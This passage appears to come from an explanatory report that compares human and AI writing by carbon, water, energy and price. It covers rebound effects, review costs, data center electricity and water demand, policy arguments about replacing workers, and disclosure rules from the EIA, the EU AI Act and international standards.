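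Emissions per unit of output then fall while total emissions stay level or rise. This supports the claim that AI lets people produce more for a given amount of pollution, but not the claim that each page removes 2,900 grams from the atmosphere. Total emissions fall only if the new work replaces something dirtier or directly reduces emissions, as installing insulation does.

Producing more also raises incomes, and people with more money usually consume more, which could add to emissions long after the original office has closed. Luccioni and colleagues count such changes as economy-wide rebound effects. They expect these effects to be especially large for technologies with many uses, and economists have found them difficult to estimate.

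People may also take some of the gain as time off. Someone who drives 20 miles a day for work would emit about 350 kilograms less a year by going from five working days a week to four. That is about as much as 88,000 AI pages emit at 4 grams each, but the saving disappears if the person drives just as far on the extra day off.

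## Are prices a better measure than energy or carbon?

When AI frees an hour of a writer's time, the gain depends on what the writer does with it. Economists account for this by defining the resource cost of a job, also called its opportunity cost, as the value of what the same inputs would have produced in their best alternative use. If a writer spends an hour on a page instead of editing a manual for $60, the page costs $60, no matter how little electricity the writer uses.

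The opportunity cost of a page excludes the food and housing that sustain the writer, as well as past spending on schooling or on training a model. The avoidable footprint excludes the same things. But if the writer would otherwise do another job at the same desk, an hour of writing has an avoidable footprint close to zero, while its opportunity cost is the full value of that other job.

Pay is a rough measure of this value, because an employer has to offer about as much as other employers would. It is a poor measure for someone who would otherwise be out of work, because an hour of work takes only their free time, which they may value at far less than the wage.

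### From $12 a page to $92

Ren and colleagues multiplied the writer's 100 minutes by the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to get $12.08 a page. For the AI, they multiplied 667 output tokens by $120 per million tokens to get 8 cents, so the human page cost 150 times as much. They left out the writer's benefits and the tokens in the prompt. For India, they used a minimum wage of $6 a day, or 75 cents an hour, which brings the human page to $1.25, or 16 times the AI's cost.

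The minimum wage is a poor estimate of what a professional writer could earn elsewhere. The median American writer earned $36.98 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, and the median editor earned about the same. These figures exclude benefits and the 65% of writers who are self-employed. In the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), an hour of professional work costs employers an average of $73.94, 48% more than the $50.06 they pay in wages. At the same markup, a writer or editor costs about $55 an hour.

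AI prices have moved the other way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 500-word page costs less than 3 cents at the output rate. If the model reads a 1,000-token prompt and reasons for 5,000 tokens before it answers, the page costs about 23 cents, because companies bill the reasoning as output.

The table below updates the comparison, then adds the time people spend on the AI's page. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier carbon calculation: a person spends ten minutes prompting and checking each draft, rejects half the drafts, and spends 15 minutes repairing each one they keep.

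| | Writer alone | AI route | Human-to-AI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and GPT-4-32k, from Ren and colleagues | $12.08 | $0.08 | 150 |
| Typical writer and Fable 5.2, without reasoning | $92 | $0.03 | 3,400 |
| Typical writer and Fable 5.2, with reasoning | $92 | $0.23 | 390 |
| With prompting and checking | $92 | $9.40 | 9.8 |
| With rejected drafts and repairs as well | $92 | $33 | 2.8 |

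The last ratio is almost the same as the carbon ratio of about 3 that comes from counting the worker's whole-life footprint. A person spends 35 minutes on the page with AI and 100 minutes without it, and the model adds very little to either total. Price and carbon both multiply the person's hours by a constant, so they give nearly the same ratio as long as people do most of the work. If the writer could finish the page alone in 35 minutes, at about 850 words an hour, the AI route would cost more.

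*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, found a similar collapse in AI's price advantage. Running GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than paying an expert. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the job when the result isn't good enough, which was 61% of the time, using GPT-5 is only 1.18 times cheaper. It is 1.63 times cheaper if the expert instead keeps asking the model until it succeeds. Running GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper than paying an expert, but with review and rework it raised the total cost by 11%, because the expert had to redo seven jobs out of eight.

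These models are old, but the cost of review also limits the savings from newer ones. Patwardhan and colleagues' figures imply that reviewing a result costs about 24% as much as doing the job, so even a model that never failed could cut costs only about fourfold if experts reviewed everything. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the equivalent limit for time. The tasks take an expert an average of 404 minutes and reviews take 109, so GPT-5 could not make the work more than 3.6 times as fast.

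A current agent can be priced in the same way. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a professional 11.5 hours, which costs about $850 at $73.94 an hour. An agent run of ten million tokens costs about $7 on Fable 5.2 if 95% of the tokens are repeated context, which Anthropic sells at 20 cents per million. If someone spends an hour briefing the agent and checking its work, and a professional does the project when the agent fails, the average cost at Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% is about $580, a saving of 32%. If the agent spends $150 per project, the limit the index set for an earlier Claude model, the saving falls to 15%.

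A comparison in money can also include the cost of mistakes that a checker misses. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 / 0.03), or about $550 at $55 an hour. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs against company filings and told it that the drafter made a tenth of its actual number of errors. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An analyst who counted only the reviewer's time or energy would record this as an improvement.

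### Skill, chips and power

Prices reflect differences in skill that energy and carbon figures miss. Writers earn about 50% more per hour than the median American wage. If a writer gets a raise, the whole-life rule attributes more emissions to each page because the writer buys more. The page also costs more, but that is reasonable if another employer would have paid the writer as much.

Prices also reflect the scarcity of chips. An agent run of ten million tokens uses between 0.1 and 2.5 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 1 to 25 cents, or less than 4% of the run's $7 price. The rest goes toward chips, buildings, research, staff and profit. Anthropic charges twice as much per token to run Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges five times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Sol.

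*LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gives a formula for how chips and power jointly limit a data center's output:

tokens per second = min(computing capacity / computing per token, power for the chips / energy per token) × utilization

If a data center's chips could generate 3 million tokens a second but its power supply supports only 2 million, adding chips would not increase output, and every job that uses power prevents another from running. The opportunity cost of a kilowatt-hour is then the value of the other job, which may be much more than the electricity's 10-cent price. In a data center with plenty of power but too few chips, using one less kilowatt-hour would save only the 10 cents. Because cooling also uses power, one of the most efficient data centers can deliver 44% more power to its computers than an average one with the same grid connection.

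### Subsidies, markups and taxes

A price is a good measure of resource cost only if it covers everything the seller uses up and little else. The price of an AI-written page usually leaves out the damage from the data center's emissions, because the people harmed aren't party to the sale. A writer's pay likewise leaves out the damage from the writer's drive to the office.

AI companies may also sell below cost. Ren and colleagues warned that OpenAI's prices "may be heavily subsidized" to attract users. But a company with few rivals can charge well above cost. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* reports that list prices vary more than tenfold between providers. The paper does not adjust these prices for quality, speed or subsidies, so it does not treat them as evidence of what a token costs to produce.

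This uncertainty matters less when people check the work. If Fable 5.2 cost five times its list price to run, the checked and repaired page would cost about $34 instead of $33. An unchecked agent's work would cost five times as much.

Because of taxes, the price of human labor can overstate its cost. Of the $73.94 an hour that employers spend on a professional, $4.49 goes to legally required benefits, mostly Social Security and Medicare, and the worker pays income tax as well. If the worker would otherwise do an equally well-paid job, another employer would pay the same taxes, so the hour is worth the full $73.94. If the worker would otherwise take the hour off, they would lose only their take-home pay by doing so, and the $73.94 overstates the cost.

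### Does energy determine prices?

Some researchers have argued that energy is the more fundamental measure and that prices follow it. In the 1920s Frederick Soddy, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, came to see energy as the driving force of the economy. In a 1971 book, the ecologist Howard Odum came close to proposing an energy theory of value, which holds that the economic value of goods is proportional to the energy needed to produce them. Slesser, who recounts this history, reports that economists find the idea "odious."

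Costanza and Herendeen compared the dollar output of 85 American industries with the energy embodied in their inputs. For 1967, embodied energy explained 39% of the variation in output when they left labor out. When they included the energy embodied in labor, by treating households as an industry that sells labor, the figure rose to 87%.

Herendeen had earlier objected that counting labor forces such a result, which would make it a mathematical artifact. To check, they recalculated it with other patterns of labor use:

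| Labor assigned to each industry | Variation in output explained |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Actual labor | 87% |
| In proportion to value added | 83% |
| In proportion to total inputs | 46% |
| "Mirror image": little where the real figure is high, and the reverse | 1% |

They concluded that the correlation isn't an artifact, because adding a large amount of labor in the wrong places destroys it. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the third row supports a weaker one. Assigning labor in proportion to value added, without any data on actual labor, worked almost as well as using the real figures. Value added is roughly an industry's wages, profits and taxes, which make up much of the price of what it sells. Much of the correlation may therefore come from putting a large part of the price into the energy measure and then comparing that measure with the price.

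The correlation between embodied energy and price is also loose. In 1967 a dollar of chemical products embodied about 11 times as much energy as a dollar of real estate. Costanza and Herendeen limit their claim to large groups of goods and don't expect it to hold for individual transactions, so it can't be used to work out what one page is worth. If energy were exactly proportional to price, the energy ratio would always equal the cost ratio, and calculating both would be redundant.

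Real estate also illustrates the economists' main complaint, that energy isn't the only scarce resource. Much of its price is for land, which takes no energy to make. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose view Slesser reports, thought that energy analysts' obsession with energy obscured the scarcity of land, water and copper. Slesser's own research on protein production supports this. Farms and factories that produced more protein per hectare used more energy per hectare, so choosing the method that used the least energy would require more land.

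Slesser replied that energy is special because nothing can replace it and, apart from time, it is the only natural resource that people can't recycle. He didn't want energy analysis to replace economics, and he accepted that it contains less information than prices about current activity, but he thought it might give a better idea of future costs. The energy needed to make ammonia, for example, fell for decades and then leveled off, which energy analysts took as a sign that ammonia's price wouldn't keep falling. Energy figures could similarly help predict the cost of AI, because they don't change when a company starts or stops subsidizing its prices.

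### Liters in different rivers

Combining several resources into one score requires an exchange rate between them, and the right rate can depend on where and when people use them. Carbon is the simplest case, because a ton of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever it comes from.

Water differs because a liter matters more where water is scarce. By Ren and colleagues' figures, writing one page with Llama-3-70B consumes about 61 milliliters at power plants and 9 at the data center. The human writer consumes 5.7 liters, of which a little over half is used at home and the rest evaporates at power plants. These uses may draw on different rivers. Ren and colleagues double the AI's figure to cover manufacturing, which makes the writer's total 40 times the AI's. Weighting liters by scarcity would reverse the ranking if the AI's water came from places where water was more than 40 times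 as scarce.

The cost of electricity depends on the hour. On a sunny afternoon, a grid may have more solar power than it can use, while a kilowatt-hour used in the evening may require burning gas. An agent can often wait for a cheaper hour, but an annual average doesn't reflect the savings.

One resource can also substitute for another. Suppose a data center stops evaporating water for cooling and uses 15% more electricity instead. For an agent task that takes 2.5 kilowatt-hours, this saves about 2.8 liters of water at the data center but adds about 140 grams of CO2 and half a liter of water use at power plants. That trade could be worth making in a desert but not in a rainy region. A single score with fixed weights would be the same in both places. Local prices could reflect this difference, but only if they rise when water is scarce, and many utilities charge the same in wet and dry years.

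### Adding a carbon price

Where carbon is emitted hardly matters, so an analyst can add the same carbon price to both sides of a comparison. The table below uses a price of $200 per metric ton of CO2e and the page with rejected drafts and repairs. It includes the worker's whole-life footprint on both sides, which is the broadest choice.

| | Writer alone | AI with checking and repairs |
|---|---|---|
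| Labor, at $55 an hour | $91.67 | $32.08 |
| AI, at list price | none | $0.47 |
| Emissions | 2,900 g | 1,000 g |
| Carbon cost, at $200 a ton | $0.58 | $0.20 |
| Total | $92.25 | $32.75 |

The ratio is still 2.8. An opportunity-cost calculation would count only avoidable emissions, which could be much lower. If the writer's 4-watt laptop is the only avoidable source on the human side, the writer emits 2.6 grams. The AI route emits about 9 grams, counting two drafts and 35 minutes of laptop use. The AI route then emits more, but the carbon price would have to exceed $9 million a ton to outweigh its $59 cost advantage.

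Carbon matters slightly more when an agent works alone. At the high estimate of 1.07 kilograms, the carbon cost of an agent task would be 21 cents, about 3% of its $7 price. Where power plants already pay for their emissions, the price of electricity includes part of this cost, so adding the full 21 cents would count that part twice.

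## How are these comparisons used in arguments about AI policy?

Most people arguing about AI policy take one ratio of human to AI emissions, or one figure for a chatbot query, and conclude that the public should worry less about AI, that employers should use more of it, or that everyone should use less. They rarely account for drafts, time spent checking the output, or avoidable emissions.

### From one question to a thousand terawatt-hours

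The argument for worrying less goes like this:

1. AI uses less energy than a person doing the same task.
2. A technology that uses less energy than what it replaces doesn't cause an energy problem.
3. Therefore, worry about AI's energy use is overdone.

Landymore took Sam Altman's remark about the energy it takes to "train a human" as an attempt to play down AI's environmental impact. But Altman's claim concerned only the energy used to answer a single question.

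The second premise is the weak one because it holds only if the old energy use stops and people don't use the new technology much more than the old one. A per-task ratio doesn't measure either of these.

Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, show that energy use per AI task can fall sharply while total use rises. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If every task took a tenth as much energy as a year earlier, those data centers must have done about 15 times as much work (1.5 / 0.1). The big AI providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work, including a share of model training. This calculation is crude because some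 tasks became more efficient than others, but it fits the IEA's explanation in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that more people are using AI and that energy-intensive uses such as agents are growing.

Short chats account for little of the electricity that data centers use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of data centers' current use. Showing that a chatbot uses fewer resources than a person to write a page therefore addresses only a small part of the electricity use people worry about.

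The table below gives totals for all data centers, including those that do no AI work. The world figures come from the IEA, and the US figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

| | Electricity | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% |
| World, 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | 3% |
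| United States, 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| United States, 2030 (projected) | 649 TWh | 11.8% |

The American projection ranges from 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's November 2026 outlook raises the world figure for 2030 to roughly 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a total projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025.

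Someone who thinks the worry is overdone could make a better case from the totals than from the ratio. Data centers will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tons by 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. Steel, cars and heating matter more for the global climate.

The emissions saved by replacing human labor are unlikely to cancel that growth. Doubling to 350 million tons adds about 175 million tons a year. In the invoice study by Gosmar and Zenezini, one worker's office and commute emit about 770 kilograms a year, so AI would have to eliminate these emissions for about 230 million workers to offset the increase. Even if each worker had driven 20 miles a day, which emits about 1.8 tons a year, AI would have to eliminate the commutes of about 100 million. AI is responsible for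 only part of the increase, but offsetting that part would still require eliminating a very large number of commutes.

AI could also save energy in ways unrelated to replacing people, such as running factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save the equivalent of 3% of global final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year. Because these opposing effects are about the same size, nobody can yet be sure whether AI will raise or lower total energy use.

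### Should work move to the cleaner worker?

Ren and colleagues go further than telling people to worry less. They write that AI's environmental advantage over human labor "creates a strong ethical argument" for its widespread adoption. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. AI emits less than a person writing the same page.
2. Lower emissions are a moral reason to prefer one way of working over another.
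3. Therefore, there is a strong moral reason to move writing from people to AI.

Most of a writer's emissions continue after AI takes over the writing, but the argument assumes without saying so that they stop. Ren and colleagues partly concede this. They consider it improbable that AI will simply replace people, and accept that it could lead to "either a net reduction or increase in environmental impact." If the net effect could be an increase, the moral argument can't be strong until somebody measures that effect.

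The argument also leads to conclusions that few people would accept as climate policy. The same method assigns an Indian writer about a quarter of an American writer's emissions per page. If low emissions per page were a strong reason to replace American writers with AI, they would also be a strong reason to replace them with Indian writers, or with anyone too poor to own a car.

Even if replacing a writer did stop all of the writer's emissions, the reduction would be a weak reason to replace anyone. At a carbon price of $200 a ton, an American writer's whole-life footprint for a page costs 58 cents, compared with about $92 for the labor. An employer will decide based on the cost of the labor and the quality of the page, and the writer is harmed by losing the $92 in income. Ren and colleagues weigh job losses and misinformation against the environmental benefit and suggest spending money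 on retraining, but they wrongly treat the benefit as large enough to need balancing against the harm to workers.

### Seventeen gallons

The argument for using AI less starts from the opposite premise, that AI uses more resources per task than the alternative. In New Delhi, Altman complained about one version of this argument, that people shouldn't use ChatGPT because each query takes 17 gallons of water. He called the figure "completely untrue," Landymore reports, and he was right. Seventeen gallons is about 64 liters, roughly 1,400 times the 45 milliliters that Mistral AI reports for a response, and Mistral's is one of the higher credible figures.

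Altman also said that data centers no longer rely on evaporative cooling. That may be true of OpenAI's newest sites, but it isn't true of the industry. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the water research group Pacific Institute, collects recent figures for 65 data centers, mostly from Google and Microsoft. A typical one consumed 74% of the water it took in, and much of the water data centers use for cooling evaporates.

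The programming study by Jahangirova and colleagues supports a more careful version of the premise. It found that AI-assisted programming emitted 33 times as much as manual programming. But the manual figure counted only a laptop, which emitted about 1.6 grams an hour, and 33 times that is about 53 grams, as much as a car emits in 700 feet. Emissions that small could justify a limit only if the work were nearly worthless or if people did an enormous amount of it. The ratio doesn't establish either, so the argument needs another premise about the value of the work or the total amount of it.

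Schön and colleagues, writing for the German Informatics Society, want tighter control of AI, without relying on a ratio of its resource use to that of human labor. They argue that AI's total burden is growing and that the harm falls mostly on marginalized communities while a few companies collect most of the benefits. Before releasing a model or deploying it widely, developers would have to complete a standardized life-cycle assessment and pass a test weighing social benefits against environmental harm.

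This is a better argument for limits, but the test would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Nobody knows when it is released how many people will use it, or whether they will use it to design insulation or send spam. Officials could apply the test more easily to a data center, whose size, location and power supply are known before construction starts.

### Who faces the double standard?

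Critics say that comparing AI with people excuses AI's growth. The comparison does have that effect when someone uses the ratio of AI's resource use to a person's to answer a question about AI's total resource use, though not everyone who makes the comparison intends this. Ren and colleagues say they don't want to derail efforts to reduce AI's footprint.

Another complaint is that the comparison demeans workers. Landymore accused Altman of trying to "make you feel bad for being alive." This objection applies more to comparisons that use the whole-life rule, which count everything that keeps a person alive as an input to their work and so make sleeping and eating look like inefficiencies. A comparison that counts only the office, the commute and the laptop implies nothing about the person's value.

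Defenders of AI reply that critics hold it to a standard they don't apply to other tools or workers. They have a point about individual uses. According to the IEA, a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time, and few people feel obliged to justify leaving a television on for a minute.

But the defenders are wrong about disclosure. The United States and the European Union require energy labels on dishwashers, while most AI companies publish no energy figures for their models. AI isn't held to a special standard on total demand either. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers will account for a third of the growth in American electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and any industry responsible for that much growth would face questions.

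The writing studies apply the unusual standard to the human worker. Employers that report their emissions may count staff commuting, but they don't count employees' vacations.

### What a town needs to know

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center near a small town and tells the council that AI writes a page with one seven-hundredth of the emissions a person would produce writing it. Even if that ratio were exactly right, it wouldn't help the council decide, because it would be the same for a data center of any size and doesn't account for where the effects occur. The data center would strain the town's wells and power lines, while any savings from smaller offices would go to other cities, where most of the people whose work AI might replace live.

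The global percentages don't help the council either, because data centers cluster in certain places. In 2023 they used nearly 26% of Virginia's electricity but only 2.8% of New York's, according to figures in the brief by Cooley and Shimabuku. The IEA says a large AI data center can demand over 100 megawatts, as much electricity as 100,000 households use, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build all of them, but a grid operator has to plan for each one that seems likely to be built.

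Water use varies even more. The 65 data centers in the Pacific Institute's sample took in between 270 and 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000. About three-quarters of the water was drinkable. The daily figures are annual averages, and peak demand can be much higher because data centers need the most cooling on hot days, when a town may also have the least water to spare. Cooley and Shimabuku also cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

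The industry's usual measure of water efficiency is the liters a data center consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The American average was about 0.36 in 2023, while one estimate for AI data centers is 1.8. Cooley and Shimabuku warn that this measure is insufficient for judging local impacts, and a simple calculation shows why:

| | Smaller site | Larger site |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by the computers | 100 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
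| Water per kilowatt-hour | 1.8 liters | 0.36 liters |
| Water consumed per day | 1.1 million gallons | 2.3 million gallons |

The larger site is five times as efficient but consumes twice as much water. A town with 1.5 million gallons a day to spare could supply only the smaller one.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water directly in 2023 and about 800 billion liters indirectly, mostly at power plants. The indirect consumption belongs in a national assessment, but since that water may come from a river hundreds of miles away, a town's assessment should include it only if the power plant shares the town's water supply.

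The effect on electricity bills is local too. The IEA says a new data center can raise prices where supply is tight, because the utility has to build power plants and lines. It can lower them where there is spare capacity, by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Regulators also decide who pays for the upgrades. Emissions also depend on the region. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030, IEA warns*, reports that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030, while renewables will meet around 70% of demand from data centers in the European Union.

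A council deciding on a proposed data center needs to know the site's electricity and water use on the worst day of the year, the spare capacity of the local systems, the air pollution from any on-site generators, and the terms on which the developer will pay for upgrades. It should compare these with what would happen on the same land without the data center.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

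Other decisions call for other comparisons:

| Decision | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Buying software for an office | Cost and avoidable emissions per accepted result, with the software and without it |
| Siting a data center | Local electricity, water, pollution and bills, with the data center and without it |
| Setting a carbon price | The damage from one more ton of CO2e and the cost of avoiding it |
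| Reporting a company's emissions | The company's total emissions from year to year, under the same rules |
| Retraining workers | Their likely jobs and pay, with the training and without it |

A human-to-AI ratio directly informs only the first decision, and a published ratio is a poor substitute for a trial. An office that processes invoices could time its clerks on a hundred of its own documents, first without the software and then with it, including corrections. This would show how many hours the software saves, which determines nearly all of the cost and emissions. The office could then consider whether it would give up any desks.

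A government setting a carbon price doesn't need to know whether people or AI emit less carbon per page, because the same price applies to every ton. The price would have little effect on the choice between a writer and a model. But on the average American grid, $200 a ton would add about 8 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour, nearly doubling a 10-cent price, and that would strongly affect where AI companies build and what kind of power they buy.

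A company's emissions report is an attributional account of what the company and its suppliers emit. Suppose an insurer replaces 16 clerks with AI and closes their office. Its report should include the emissions from the AI service and leave out the office and the commutes, which have ended. It shouldn't subtract the clerks' home heating or personal flights, which were never in the report. If the clerks find jobs at a bank, their commutes move to the bank's report, so the insurer's total falls without an equal fall in society's emissions. For reasons like this, the GHG Protocol, the accounting standard that most companies use, keeps claims about avoided emissions separate from a company's emissions inventory.

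Carbon matters least in decisions about retraining. The two-year course in the earlier example emits about 1.6 tons per student, which would cost $320 at $200 a ton. A human-to-AI ratio of 700 instead of 3 doesn't make a clerk any easier to retrain. Whether to offer the course depends on how many workers will lose their jobs, what employers want, and whether similar courses have helped people find work.

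### What companies have to disclose

Governments have started to collect better data, mostly about buildings. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, announced three pilot surveys covering 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). The surveys collect data on electricity consumption, energy sources, the site, its servers and its cooling.

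The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that, under the procedure it was using, responses to its pilot surveys of data centers had to be voluntary. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the pilots cover only a fraction of American data centers and that each company has to describe only one of its sites. EIA planned to finish the pilots by September 30, 2026, and then develop a mandatory survey.

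A mandatory survey would greatly improve estimates of total demand. Smith and colleagues currently have to estimate it from equipment shipments and assumptions about how hard each server runs. When they raised the idle power and the utilization of servers running AI models from 20% to 30%, their projection for 2030 rose by 133 TWh, more than two-thirds of the electricity that all American data centers used in 2024. Operators could remove much of this uncertainty by reporting their meter readings.

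State rules mostly concern totals that don't isolate AI use. California's climate disclosure law requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their own operations and purchased electricity starting in 2026, and emissions from their suppliers starting in 2027. A large AI customer would include its AI use in the supplier figure, which also covers purchases such as paper and plane tickets and would not show how much came from AI.

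The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and they may base an estimate on the computing they used. They give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. Most open models are exempt. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers document the energy used in training, but for inference they document only the amount of computing a sample task takes, because the energy also depends on the hardware and the data center. Other EU rules require operators of all but the smallest data centers to report their energy and water use each year.

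International standards offer methods rather than data. ISO/IEC 21031, a standard for software emissions, divides a program's operational and embodied emissions by a functional unit. A company chooses its own unit, so it could report emissions per query without reporting how many queries failed. L.1480, a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is closer to a consequential assessment, because analysts following it compare a digital service with what would have happened without it and consider rebound effects. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

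The table below matches these measures to the figures that a fair comparison needs.

| Measure | What it could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| EIA surveys and EU data center reports | Electricity use by site, which helps in dividing a data center's burden among its tasks | How much of it each model or task used |
| EU AI Act | Energy for training | The number of uses to divide it by, and the energy for inference in real service |
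| ISO/IEC 21031 | Emissions per unit of software use | Whether the output was good enough |
| ITU L.1480 | A method for estimating the change in emissions | Measurements to put into it |

An analyst couldn't learn from any of these measures how long the job takes a person, how often someone accepts the AI's result, or how long checking it takes. Disclosures by AI companies can't provide most of these figures, so employers and researchers have to get them from trials, as the Swedish researchers did when they compared radiologists working with and without AI.

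Only AI companies can report how much electricity a typical agent task uses, where it ran, and how many uses the resources used for training should be divided among. The IEA asks for more systematic disclosure of energy use, and Schön and colleagues want independent verification to replace companies' own reports. Comparisons with human labor would benefit most from metered energy use for agent tasks completed on commercial services, for which only rough estimates exist.
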